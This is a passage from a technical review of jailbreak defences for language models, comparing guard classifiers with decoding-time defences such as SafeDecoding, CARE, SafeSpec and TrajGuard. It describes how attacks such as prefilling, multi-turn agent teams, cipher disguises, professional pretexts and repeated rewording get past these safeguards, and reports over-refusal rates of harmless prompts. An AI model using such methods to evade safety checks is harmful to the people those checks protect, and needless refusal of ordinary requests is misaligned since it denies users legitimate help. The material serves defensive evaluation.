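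The benign pass rate, the share of harmless prompts that the guard allows, matters as much as recall. DARWIN-Guard passed nearly 100% of prompts from six standard sets of exam-style questions, such as school science and maths problems, which a guard should rarely flag. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it passed 97.6% of those in XSTest but only 80.0% of those in JBB-Benign. Both rates were the highest of the group. YuFeng-XGuard passed 94.0% and 59.0%.

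When the disguised harmless prompts were left out of training, the guard's pass rate on JBB-Benign fell to 59.0%, and with no harmless training prompts at all it fell to 25.0%. Recall rose slightly in both cases, apparently because the guard had become more likely to flag any prompt.

The researchers also tested whether the attacker needs to keep changing. A guard trained on a fixed set of attacks from the final version of the attacker had an average recall of 89.6%. This gave it nearly half of DARWIN-Guard's improvement over the original Qwen3Guard. The rest came from generating new attacks against each new version of the guard.

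Qi, Wu and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks by disguising 100 harmful requests in ways they had left out of the training. An early version of the guard classified 54% of the disguised prompts as safe, and the final version classified 26% as safe. Every version was tested on the same prompts, so the test did not let an attacker adjust them after seeing the guard's output.

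## The case for joining detection and decoding

A decoding defence must both recognise risk and change the reply. A guard model recognises risk with a classifier trained for that purpose, but the whole reply is usually discarded when it flags a risk. Some researchers treat detection and intervention as separable. Their systems check for risk with as little computation as possible and change generation only when they detect it. LightDefense and AISA already work partly like this, because they leave the target model's probabilities alone when a request looks harmless.

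The main argument for separating the jobs is that constant steering damages harmless replies. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied a simple form of contrastive decoding to Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting α times the logits of an uncensored version of the model at every token. Raising α from 0 to 1 cut harmful replies from 12.3% to 6.6%. But the quality score for replies that were safe without any defence fell from 64.5 to almost 0. This score is based on paired comparisons with GPT-4o's answers.

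The formula probably caused much of that collapse. At α = 1, the subtraction leaves only the ratio of the two models' probabilities. A sensible word with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50 gets a ratio of 1.2, while a nonsensical one with 0.0001 and 0.00001 gets a ratio of 10 and ranks higher. DExperts avoids this by discarding unlikely tokens first. But even gentler methods can do harm. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeDecoding raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of ordinary exam questions from 1 to 393 out of 500, measured by keyword matching.

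Steering only after an alarm also has a price. Suppose a jailbreak works on the undefended model with probability a, the detector catches a share d of attacks, and steering makes a share s of the replies it touches safe. If these are independent, the attack success rate is:

$$a\,(1 - d\,s)$$

Blocking everything the detector flags gives a(1 − d), and steering every reply gives a(1 − s). Let a be 80%, and let d and s both be 90%. Suppose also that the detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests, and that steering causes a refusal in 20% of the harmless replies it touches:

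| Design | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Block whatever the detector flags | 8% | 10% |
| Steer every reply | 8% | 20% |
| Steer only after an alarm | 15.2% | 2% |

The joined system stops fewer attacks than either part alone, because both parts have to work. Its advantage is that it refuses fewer harmless requests, since a user gets a refusal only when both parts make a mistake.

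### CARE: roll back, criticise, continue

CARE keeps the latest 40 tokens of a reply in a buffer that the user cannot yet see. It works as follows:

1. The target model writes as usual. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model reads the request and the whole reply so far, including the buffer.
2. If the guard flags the text, the software deletes the buffer and returns the target to its state 40 tokens earlier.
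3. An intervention fills the buffer again, and the guard checks the result.
4. After five failed attempts, the software lets the target carry on anyway.

The intervention can be any decoding method. Hu and colleagues propose one they call introspection. The software shows the target the request and its flagged reply, and prompts it for a brief self-criticism that starts with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism goes into the empty buffer, and the target continues from there. Autoregressive consistency then helps the defender, because after an apology the target is likely to continue more carefully.

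In one example, a user asks how people fake being hit by a car to extort money from drivers. The undefended model lists techniques. With CARE, the model starts a similar list, breaks off with an apology and explains how drivers can protect themselves. Most readers would notice the apology because it appears in the middle of a sentence, although Hu and colleagues describe the process as invisible to the user.

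One experiment compared introspection with other interventions under the same guard, using questions from BeaverTails, a safety test set. Resampling lets the target model try again. ARGS adds the guard's safety scores to the logits of the ten most likely next tokens. The wait is the average number of tokens the user waits for, counting 40 at the start and another 40 for each attempt.

| Intervention after an alarm | Harmful replies (%) | Quality score | Wait (tokens) |
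|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 10.1 | 58.3 | 66 |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 1 | 4.6 | 49.6 | 58 |
| ARGS | 6.6 | 56.2 | 61 |
| Fixed apology, no self-criticism | 6.1 | 55.2 | 54 |
| Introspection | 4.5 | 56.0 | 57 |

Resampling did little, probably because the text before the buffer already pointed towards a harmful answer. Introspection was about as safe as contrastive decoding and reduced quality less. Inserting the apology without self-criticism achieved about 70% of introspection's improvement over resampling, so much of the benefit comes from forcing the model to change direction.

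Contrastive decoding provides the clearest evidence for separating detection from steering. With the same formula and α, its quality score was 0.01 when it ran on every token and 49.6 when it ran only after an alarm. When Hu and colleagues left it on for the rest of the reply after the first alarm, without further checks, harmful replies fell to 3.5% and quality fell to 45.4.

The safety figures are less convincing because the same classifier was both the guard and the judge, so any harmful reply it missed counted as safe. The reported rate of harmful replies mostly measures how often the guard rejected all five attempts. If the software had refused after the fifth rejection, the rate would have been close to zero even with a poor guard. The test also used only one target model and ordinary harmful questions, not jailbreaks.

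A longer buffer helped more than extra attempts. With a short buffer and up to 28 attempts, the share of harmful replies levelled off at about 4.5%. Hu and colleagues report about 1% with a longer buffer and a single attempt, at an average wait of 120 tokens. However, the longest buffer they list is 60 tokens, and by their formula the average wait could reach 120 only if every reply triggered an alarm. Either that happened or the settings are misreported.

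### SafeSpec: checking each drafted step

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the safety check inside a form of speculative sampling, the technique SSD also uses. A small draft model writes a whole reasoning step, and the target model processes it and scores its quality. A small classifier attached to the target's last layer uses the same forward pass to estimate how safe the text is, so the check adds almost no computation.

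If the safety score is below 0.4, the software deletes the step. It inserts a sentence telling the model to check whether the text is harmful and, if so, to end with a refusal. The draft model then writes 20 candidates for the next step, and the software keeps the one with the highest safety score.

If each candidate has a probability p of being safe, the chance that at least one of K candidates is safe is:

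$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If the classifier judges each candidate safe with independent probability p, the chance that it judges at least one of 20 safe is 64% when p is 5% and 99% when p is 20%. The inserted sentence is meant to raise p. On Qwen3-32B, seven attacks succeeded on average 65% of the time without a defence, 44% with 20 candidates but no inserted sentence, 27% with the sentence and one candidate, and 7% with both. However, a candidate that the classifier judges safe may still be harmful, and choosing the highest of 20 scores favours any harmful candidate that fools the classifier.

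The researchers ran SafeDecoding and SecDecoding against the same attacks. They also tested a conventional guard, the smallest Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters), which read the finished reply and replaced it with a refusal if it was unsafe. The table gives the average attack success rate and the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts refused. The DeepSeek model has 70 billion parameters.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B: attacks | Qwen3-32B: refusals | DeepSeek: attacks | DeepSeek: refusals |
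|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 1 | 51 | 3 |
| SafeDecoding | 32 | 20 | 9 | 16 |
| SecDecoding | 22 | 42 | 53 | 3 |
| Small guard, then refusal | 2 | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| SafeSpec's classifier, then refusal | 1 | 73 | 2 | 64 |
| SafeSpec | 7 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

The last two rows use the same classifier, so comparing them shows the effect of steering. Refusing whenever the classifier raised an alarm stopped nearly every attack but also blocked most of the harmless prompts. Steering the model instead of refusing automatically let a few more attacks through and removed most of the wrongful refusals, as the earlier arithmetic predicts.

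The small guard stopped more attacks than SafeSpec but refused about twice as many harmless prompts. This does not show that SafeSpec would beat a good guard. Xu, Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest model to represent a service with little spare memory, and a larger one might refuse fewer harmless prompts. SafeSpec's classifier was trained on labels from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, so it benefited indirectly from a much larger guard. Its training data also included 50 other XSTest prompts and DeepInception attacks built on different requests. The paper does not name the judge that decided which attacks succeeded.

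SafeSpec does most of its extra work on jailbreak prompts, where it intervened 3.81 times per prompt, compared with 0.04 times per ordinary maths or science question. Its draft model made it 2.06 times as fast as the undefended model on the ordinary questions, but it ran 0.87 times as fast on jailbreaks.

### Gradient-Controlled Decoding: one check, then a preset refusal

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) checks the prompt once, before the reply begins. For a given prompt and first word, the gradient shows how training would change each of the model's weights to make that word more likely. GradSafe, an earlier detector, relied on the finding that harmful prompts paired with "Sure" produce similar gradients.

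The new method computes one gradient for "Sure" and another for "Sorry". It compares each with the average gradient for a set of harmful reference prompts, using only the parts of the model where harmful and harmless examples differ most. If both similarities exceed their thresholds, it flags the prompt, starts the reply with "Sorry, I can't" and lets the target model continue.

This method chooses the opening words without any randomness, unlike SafeDecoding. Chiniya and colleagues call this a deterministic guarantee, but it covers only the preset words. The model could still comply after apologizing, as Guanaco did under SafeDecoding.

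The system's success depends on its detector, which caught 72.7% of harmful prompts in ToxicChat, 91.0% in XSTest and 99.8% in AdvBench. The attack success rates were 27.3%, 9.0% and 0.2% respectively, equal to the share of harmful prompts that the detector missed in each dataset.

The evidence that two words work better than one is also weak. On XSTest, false positives fell from 7.1% with GradSafe, which uses one word, to 3.3% with two words, but missed attacks rose from 5.0% to 9.0%. On ToxicChat, missed attacks fell from 33.6% to 27.3%, but false positives rose from 1.6% to 2.5%. Moving GradSafe's threshold could produce similar trade-offs.

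A preset refusal also removes the main benefit of steering, the model's ability to recover from a false alarm. For example, one user asked how to tell a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings. The detector flagged the question, and the system replied, "Sorry, I can't help with that."

### Reading the target model's own signals

Other methods, such as TrajGuard, SafeProbing and LADE, check the target model's internal states or probabilities for warning signs. All three respond by blocking or ending the reply, so they act more like built-in guards than decoding defences.

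*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared the target model's hidden states with those it produces for known harmless and harmful instructions. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the states often resembled the harmless group, but they drifted towards the harmful group as the model wrote its answer. The drift was almost immediate in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

TrajGuard measures this drift at eight layers. For each token, it subtracts the distance to the harmful group from the distance to the harmless one, so a higher score means more risk. It averages the scores over a sliding window of eight tokens and across the layers, and then updates a running score:

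$$p_t = 0.8\,p_{t-1} + 0.2\,\bar{r}_t$$

Here r̄ is the averaged score at the current token. An alarm requires three consecutive values of the running score p above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and r̄ jumps from 0 to 5 and stays there. The running score is then 1.0, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 and 3.4, so the alarm comes at the fifth token. If r̄ returns to 0 after one token, the running score never rises above 1.0.

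After an alarm, generation pauses and a judge reads the request and the partial reply. By default, the judge is the target model itself, prompted to give a verdict of safe or unsafe. An unsafe verdict ends the reply, and a safe one resets the running score to zero.

Across 12 attacks and four models, TrajGuard stopped about 95% of attacks on average. Attack success rates were between 2% and 10%, compared with 52% to 75% without a defence. Qwen3Guard, used as a prompt filter, let through 7% to 9% of attacks and did slightly better than TrajGuard on Mistral. The comparison favours TrajGuard because Qwen3Guard checked only prompts, and the researchers themselves found harm easier to detect in the replies.

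TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token on Vicuna. Its advertised false positive rate of under 1.5% is really an increase of 1.5 percentage points on XSTest, where the undefended Vicuna already had a rate of 37%. It added no false positives on ordinary instructions. Without the judge, false positives on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 points instead of 1.0. Running the judge every 40 tokens without the drift detector also gave an increase of 1.0 point, but added 750 milliseconds per reply instead of 190. The drift detector therefore mainly reduces the delay caused by the judge.

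SafeProbing, the method in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, uses the target model's tendency to add a disclaimer after harmful text. At randomly chosen points in the reply, it temporarily appends "Note that this is" and measures the probability that the next words are "illegal and unethical". If the typical probability per token is above about 13.5%, it stops the reply and returns a fixed refusal.

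In one reply about identity theft, the estimated probability of harm was about 1% after the introduction, 85% after a passage on collecting victims' personal details, and 0.5% after a closing paragraph about prevention, so a check only at the end would have missed the harm. On Qwen2.5-7B, checking only the finished reply stopped 33.1% of ReNeLLM attacks, while checking at 5% of tokens stopped 81.5%.

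In the main tests, SafeProbing checked 20% of tokens. Across seven attacks, it raised the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 judged safe from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral. SafeDecoding reached 32.7% and 19.3%, respectively. SafeProbing was weaker against DRA, an attack that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. On a smaller set of requests, it stopped 69% of DRA attacks on Qwen3-8B and 61% on GLM-4-9B.

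LADE, which Lee and colleagues propose, needs only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. It uses the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless requests, rather than relying on likely words such as "Sorry". It represents each request as a list of 500 numbers. If the request's average distance to the five nearest known harmful requests is small enough, LADE blocks it before the target model writes anything.

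The researchers chose the tokens using Llama 3 8B and matched them to the vocabularies of other models. They tested six models against five attacks, four with 50 prompts each and one with 104. LADE had the lowest or nearly the lowest average number of harmful replies on every model. SafeInfer slightly raised the average on Qwen2-7B, from 20.6 harmful replies per attack with no defense to 22.4.

*SelfGrader* (2026) turns a guard's logits into a graded score. A system that combines detection and decoding could use such a score to adjust its response according to the risk, as AISA does.

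The methods differ greatly in what an operator has to provide:

| Method | Output after an alarm | Access to the target | Training or reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Rewritten passage, then the rest of the reply | Control of generation and saved state | None beyond the guard's own |
| SafeSpec | Safest of 20 new steps, then the rest of the reply | Hidden states, plus a draft model | Replies to about 1,080 prompts |
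| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | Reply with a preset refusal opening | Gradients | 20 example prompts |
| TrajGuard | Reply cut off if the judge agrees | Hidden states | 18,000 instructions, plus jailbreaks for choosing layers |
| SafeProbing | Fixed refusal | Token probabilities and a fine-tuned copy for checks | About 1,000 examples |
| LADE | Request blocked | First-token probabilities | 253 harmful and 249 harmless requests |

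### When the detector misses

Joining detection and decoding loses some advantages of each. SafeDecoding can raise the probability of a refusal without first detecting the attack. A system that steers decoding only after detection loses this advantage, because its steering never runs on an attack the detector misses. It also loses some of a guard's portability. CARE can use any guard, but it has to delete tokens and restore the target model's earlier state, which a service that returns only text does not allow.

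Checking repeatedly reduces the risk of missing harmful content. Gradient-Controlled Decoding and LADE check only once, before the reply is generated, while the other four methods can still catch harm that appears later. More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm, but a false alarm matters less if the system rewrites a passage than if it refuses outright.

A detector that relies on the target's own signals may miss the same attacks that the target misses. When Liu, Liu and colleagues had a separate Qwen3Guard judge replies in TrajGuard instead of the target itself, DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna fell from 16% to 0%, and that of attacks written in cipher fell from 13% to 7%. They kept the same drift detector, so the target had been approving harmful replies that the guard rejected. However, Qwen3Guard had been trained on other examples of the same two attacks, so the gain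 might be smaller against unfamiliar ones.

Failed steering is easier to fix than a missed detection. Hu and colleagues suggest that CARE could refuse after its last failed attempt, though they did not test this. In the earlier example, a second check that caught 90% of the replies still harmful after steering would lower the attack success rate from 15.2% to 8.7%. Even a perfect second check would leave the rate at 8%, because the detector never flagged those attacks. Going lower would require a better detector or steering every reply, which would again affect harmless requests.

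## Which approach holds up better under attack

A good guard model probably stops more ready-made jailbreaks than SafeDecoding does. That judgement rests on a couple of direct comparisons, each with weaknesses, and on studies that tested only one of the two approaches. The two approaches also compare differently when the attacker can supply the start of a reply or keep trying after a refusal.

### The same model as expert and as classifier

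Xu and colleagues made one direct comparison when they tested SafeDecoding. The method normally steers replies with an expert, a copy of the target model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. For the comparison, they told the expert to classify each prompt instead. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, measured by checking replies for refusal words.

| Target | Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception |
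|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 100 | 88 | 88 | 100 |
| Vicuna | Expert as classifier | 30 | 70 | 8 | 98 |
| Vicuna | SafeDecoding | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | None | 32 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Llama 2 | Expert as classifier | 32 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Llama 2 | SafeDecoding | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

SafeDecoding won every comparison, but an expert model trained to refuse is a poor substitute for a trained guard. The expert's few training examples were all refusals, with no "safe" or "unsafe" labels, so it could not learn to tell harmful text from harmless text. A guard such as WildGuard learns from labelled examples of both.

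Xu and colleagues also noticed that the Llama 2 model often ignored the instruction to classify and responded to the request itself. That would explain why its success rates are the same as with no defence. Even when the response was a refusal, it contained no verdict for the software to act on.

Results for another defence in the same paper suggest that the problem was that particular classifier rather than classification in general. Self-Examination has the original model judge, with no extra training, whether its finished reply is harmful. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded 12% of the time against it, AutoDAN 4%, PAIR 12% and DeepInception 88%. It did better than the expert on three of the four attacks, although it had the advantage of seeing the reply.

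The SafeSpec experiments were fairer to guards because they included a purpose-built one. The smallest Qwen3Guard let through only 2% to 3% of attacks, far fewer than SafeDecoding or SecDecoding on the same two models. This is the best evidence that a trained guard stops more jailbreaks than a decoding defence on the same model. However, it comes from a single paper that does not name its judge, and the attacks were not designed to get past any of these defences.

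### When the attacker writes the opening

SafeDecoding is weakest against prefilling. Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested it against this attack while developing Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), the method that uses a small expert trained to stop partway through harmful answers. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave the target model the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of each answer and let it continue. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as judged by Qwen-max.

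| Target | Defence | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | SafeDecoding | 33.9 | 34.5 | 33.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | SSD | 3.6 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Vicuna | None | 68.2 | 68.8 | 65.8 |
| Vicuna | SafeDecoding | 64.5 | 68.8 | 65.2 |
| Vicuna | SSD | 10.9 | 10.3 | 14.5 |

SafeDecoding made almost no difference. It still runs on the first two tokens the model generates after the supplied text, but by then the reply is already complying. Its expert model was trained only on replies that refuse from the first word, so it didn't learn to switch to refusing partway through. After "Sure, here is a step-by-step", both the expert and the original model assign high probability to continuing the answer.

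SafeDecoding can only amplify a disagreement between the two models, and here there is hardly any. Suppose the target gives "guide" a probability of 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.0001, while the expert gives them 0.88 and 0.001. With α at 3, the scores are:

- "guide": 0.90 + 3 × (0.88 − 0.90) = 0.84
- "Sorry": 0.0001 + 3 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.0028

The expert model assigns a refusal ten times the probability that the target model does, but this does not change the outcome. In practice, "Sorry" would probably not be among the tokens that both models rank highly. Applying SafeDecoding to more tokens would not help much either, because the two models would probably keep assigning high probability to the same tokens.

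SSD works mainly because of how its expert was trained. When Wang, Zhu and Cheng trained Llama-2-7B itself the same way, the attack succeeded 1.2% of the time with 10 supplied tokens and 10.0% with 40, similar to the rates against SSD. Both defences weaken as the supplied text gets longer. SSD also cut the attack's success rate with 10 tokens from 46.7% to 2.5% on the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers did not test a trained guard. Prefilling, the attack that defeats SafeDecoding most completely, should be easy for a guard to catch in either the request, which is undisguised, or the reply, where the harmful answer is visible. SafeDecoding's weakness to prefilling matters much less on a hosted service that doesn't accept prefilled replies.

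### SafeDecoding on reasoning models

In a reasoning model, the two tokens that SafeDecoding adjusts usually begin a long chain of thought. *Reasoning Guard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested SafeDecoding on two small DeepSeek-R1 models against the jailbreaks GCG and PAIR and two others that target the reasoning process, AutoRAN and Mousetrap.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the average share of harmful final answers across the four attacks fell from 40% to 29% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. Much of that drop came from Mousetrap, where the share fell from 46% to 26%. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, the average fell only from 38.5% to 37%. Harmful answers to plain AdvBench requests rose from 32% to 40% on Qwen and from 22% to 28% on Llama. Judging by the percentages, each test seems to have used about 50 prompts, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

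According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, reasoning models often recognise a malicious request while restating the problem, then produce harmful steps later as they explore ways to solve it. By then, SafeDecoding has stopped adjusting token probabilities. It may also have little effect at the start. If the target and expert models both begin with "Okay", their first-token probabilities will barely differ, even if the expert would eventually refuse.

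Other ways of intervening during generation worked much better on the same models. The researchers' own method, ReasoningGuard, monitors the model's attention for signs that it has finished restating the problem, then inserts a reminder, starting with "Wait", to consider whether it should answer at all. ReasoningGuard samples ten continuations and keeps the one with the most attention on the reminder. Averaged over the same four attacks, harmful final answers fell to 3% on the Qwen version and 4.5% on the Llama version.

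The reminder's position affects safety less than one might expect. On the Llama version, putting it at the start of the reasoning left 4% of AdvBench answers harmful, compared with 2% at the later point. The start of a chain of thought is still a workable place to intervene, which fits the result Yang, Yu and colleagues got by forcing a first token such as "Safety".

SafeDecoding did better in the SafeSpec tests, where it cut the attack success rate from 51% to 9% on the larger DeepSeek model and halved it on Qwen3-32B. The two papers used different models and attacks, and perhaps trained the experts differently, so it is too early to say that SafeDecoding fails on reasoning models in general. However, its results on these models vary far more than expected from its results on Vicuna and Llama 2.

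### Nine attacks on guard models

Wang and colleagues ran a broader test of guards for *SoK*. They used nine attacks on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B:

- 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online
- GCG and AutoDAN, which optimise the prompt
- TAP, a relative of PAIR that searches a tree of possible rewordings, and LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates
- DrAttack, which splits up the request, and 315 harmful requests in Bengali
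- ActorAttack and X-Teaming, which spread the request over several turns

GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The researchers tested guards and other defences, some of which use the target model's gradients or scramble the prompt, but none that changes next-token probabilities. The results therefore don't show whether guards hold up better than SafeDecoding.

The table gives average attack success rates in per cent, with each guard checking prompts. It separates X-Teaming from the other attacks.

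| Target | Attacks | No guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | All nine | 23.7 | 22.7 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | X-Teaming | 91.0 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Other eight | 15.2 | 14.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | All nine | 62.3 | 50.6 | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | X-Teaming | 96.0 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | Other eight | 58.1 | 44.8 | 9.3 | 5.8 |

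(Wang and colleagues give 64.9% as the average for Vicuna with no guard, but their nine figures average 62.3%.)

On Llama-3-8B, WildGuard was very good against most of the nine attacks but useless against X-Teaming, which still succeeded 96% of the time. WildGuard cut the average success rate from 23.7% to 14.3% across all nine attacks, and from 15.2% to 4.1% when X-Teaming is excluded. The original Llama Guard, from 2023, did little against any of the attacks on this model.

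X-Teaming uses a team of language-model agents that plan a conversation, check the target's replies and revise the approach when it fails. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against nearly every defence. The two exceptions were on Llama-3-8B, where its success rate was 85% against SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in the prompt, and 64% against GradientCuff, which uses the target model's gradients to detect jailbreaks. On Vicuna, its success rate against GradientCuff was 93%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Vicuna's weaker safety training, because GradientCuff depends on the target's own tendency to refuse. SafeDecoding seems to depend on this too, since it was least effective on the uncensored Dolphin model.

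The results don't establish that guards cannot handle long conversations. ActorAttack also takes several turns, and WildGuard reduced its success on Llama-3-8B from 22.7% to 15.0%. However, ActorAttack's prompts were fixed in advance, whereas X-Teaming could adapt during the attack. X-Teaming was also by far the strongest attack on the undefended model, so it might have done well even with a single message. Adapting to the guard was not always enough, since TAP and LLM-Fuzzer could also adapt and WildGuard limited their success rates to 3% and 0%.

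A low attack success rate can also be due to the target model rather than the guard. WildGuard let through 80% of the Bengali requests, yet only 4.4% of them succeeded on Llama-3-8B. The rate was the same without the guard, so the guard made no difference. On Vicuna, which was more likely to comply, 18.7% succeeded with the same guard and prompts. An operator whose model has weak safety training should expect results closer to Vicuna's.

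Guard models missed different attacks depending on whether they checked prompts or replies. On Vicuna, WildGuard let 33% of DrAttack prompts succeed when it checked prompts, but only 9% when it checked replies. With LLM-Fuzzer, 1% succeeded against the prompt check, but 41% succeeded against the reply check. GuardReasoner showed the same pattern. This is a reason to use both checks, at least where the extra delay is acceptable.

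### Prompts unlike the public benchmarks

Developers often train guards on public jailbreak collections or similar data, so high scores on such collections may partly reflect familiarity. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts framed a request as research, corporate security work or ordinary business.

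Accuracy fell for every guard model in the comparison. Qwen3Guard's accuracy dropped from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests this could result from overfitting to public benchmarks or from test prompts appearing in its training data.

However, the comparison is flawed because harmless prompts made up about 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one. A guard that rarely flags anything would score much worse on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both. The estimates below use Young's overall figures to work out how many harmful prompts each guard caught, assuming that the guards correctly passed all ten harmless prompts in the new set.

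| Guard | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Harmful caught, public (%) | Harmful caught, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91 | 29 |
| WildGuard | 87.1 | 41.5 | 85 | 37 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 84.8 | 46.9 | 83 | 43 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19 |

The drop is real and very large for the three best guards. Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so nearly all of its apparent drop comes from the change in the mix of prompts.

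Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young recommends judging guards by the size of this drop, but a small drop is a poor reason to choose Granite Guardian, which caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and flagged a third of the harmless ones.

Reasonable people would also disagree about some of the new prompts. One example in the paper asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. In another, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a database. A guard may be right to allow the first, and whether it should allow the second depends on who is asking. Young reports strong agreement between annotators, but both the prompts and the labels come from the same study. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

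The study measured classification, not attack success, so it doesn't show that 71% of such attacks would succeed behind Qwen3Guard. A target model might refuse many of the prompts that the guards missed, or answer them harmlessly. However, the results show that Qwen3Guard's scores on public benchmarks are a poor guide to how it handles requests with a plausible professional excuse. Young did not test decoding defences, whose results also come largely from AdvBench and other public collections.

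Nemotron Safety Guard and Granite Guardian 3.2 answered the user's request instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their outputs, respectively. A service that never displays the guard's text would not pass the answer on, but it would have no verdict. It should block in that case, or read the probabilities of the two verdict words instead of waiting for the guard to write one. When Wang and colleagues tried 203 prompt injections on the guards in *SoK*, those guards kept classifying, though they failed to flag many of the injections.

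### What fixed attack sets leave out

Most of these figures come from prompts written or optimised before the defence was switched on. Each prompt gets one try. A real attacker who gets a refusal can reword the prompt and send it again.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how much difference it makes when the attacker can adapt. They used 300 harmful requests from HarmBench and two target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the fixed test, they sent each request to the target model once. In the adaptive test, a third language model had up to ten attempts at the same goal, writing its own prompts and reading the target's replies. It could not see the target's weights or probabilities.

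The comparison covers three defences that need no training. A self-reminder adds an instruction to the prompt to decline harmful requests. Spotlighting puts markers around the user's message and instructs the model to treat it as data, not instructions. The layered defence uses both, then has the target model reread its own reply in a fresh context. If the model classifies the reply as harmful, the software replaces it with a refusal. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

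| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

The layered defence stops nine in ten attacks on Qwen in the fixed test, but only a little over half when the attacker can try again. On Llama, spotlighting does about as well as the self-reminder in the fixed test, but the adaptive attacker beats spotlighting almost twice as often as it beats the self-reminder.

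Most of the increase on Qwen came from the extra attempts, not from anything the attacker learned. In a smaller test with 100 requests, an attacker that could not see the replies still beat the layered defence on 41 of them, compared with 48 for one that could. Simple probability explains much of this. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

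$$1 - (1 - 0.097)^{10} \approx 64\%$$

The actual figure was lower, at 45%, presumably because some requests fail however they are reworded, while others succeed after a few tries. Even so, a defence that blocks 90% of single attempts offers limited protection when attackers can easily try again. A provider can reduce the risk by limiting or suspending accounts that trigger repeated refusals, but this doesn't restrict someone who runs the model at home.

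Fixed tests also mislead if they reuse attacks made for a different system. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed them once on Llama with the same defence, and only 7% succeeded. A tester relying on those attacks would have concluded that Llama's defence was very strong.

The study tested neither a decoding defence nor a trained guard against the adaptive attacker, but two of its results are relevant to choosing between them. Checking the reply accounts for most of the layered defence's advantage over a single change to the prompt. In the fixed test on Qwen, 20.3% of attacks succeeded against spotlighting alone, 18.3% when the self-reminder was added, and 9.7% when the reply was also checked. Spotlighting and the self-reminder tended to fail on the same requests, so using both added little. A second defence seems to help most when it works differently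 from the first, which favours combining a decoding defence with a guard over using two of either.

An early version of the layered defence also shows the danger of relying on one detector. It used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. The classifier let 116 of the 300 harmful requests through without protection, and these requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and protected every request.

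*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a fixed test of eight open-weight models with no added defence. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, sent each model 264 harmful requests, both in plain form and inside known single-turn jailbreaks, and reported results for eleven attacks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three models with up to 31 billion parameters got worse by about 21 percentage points on average, which implies almost no average change for the five larger ones.

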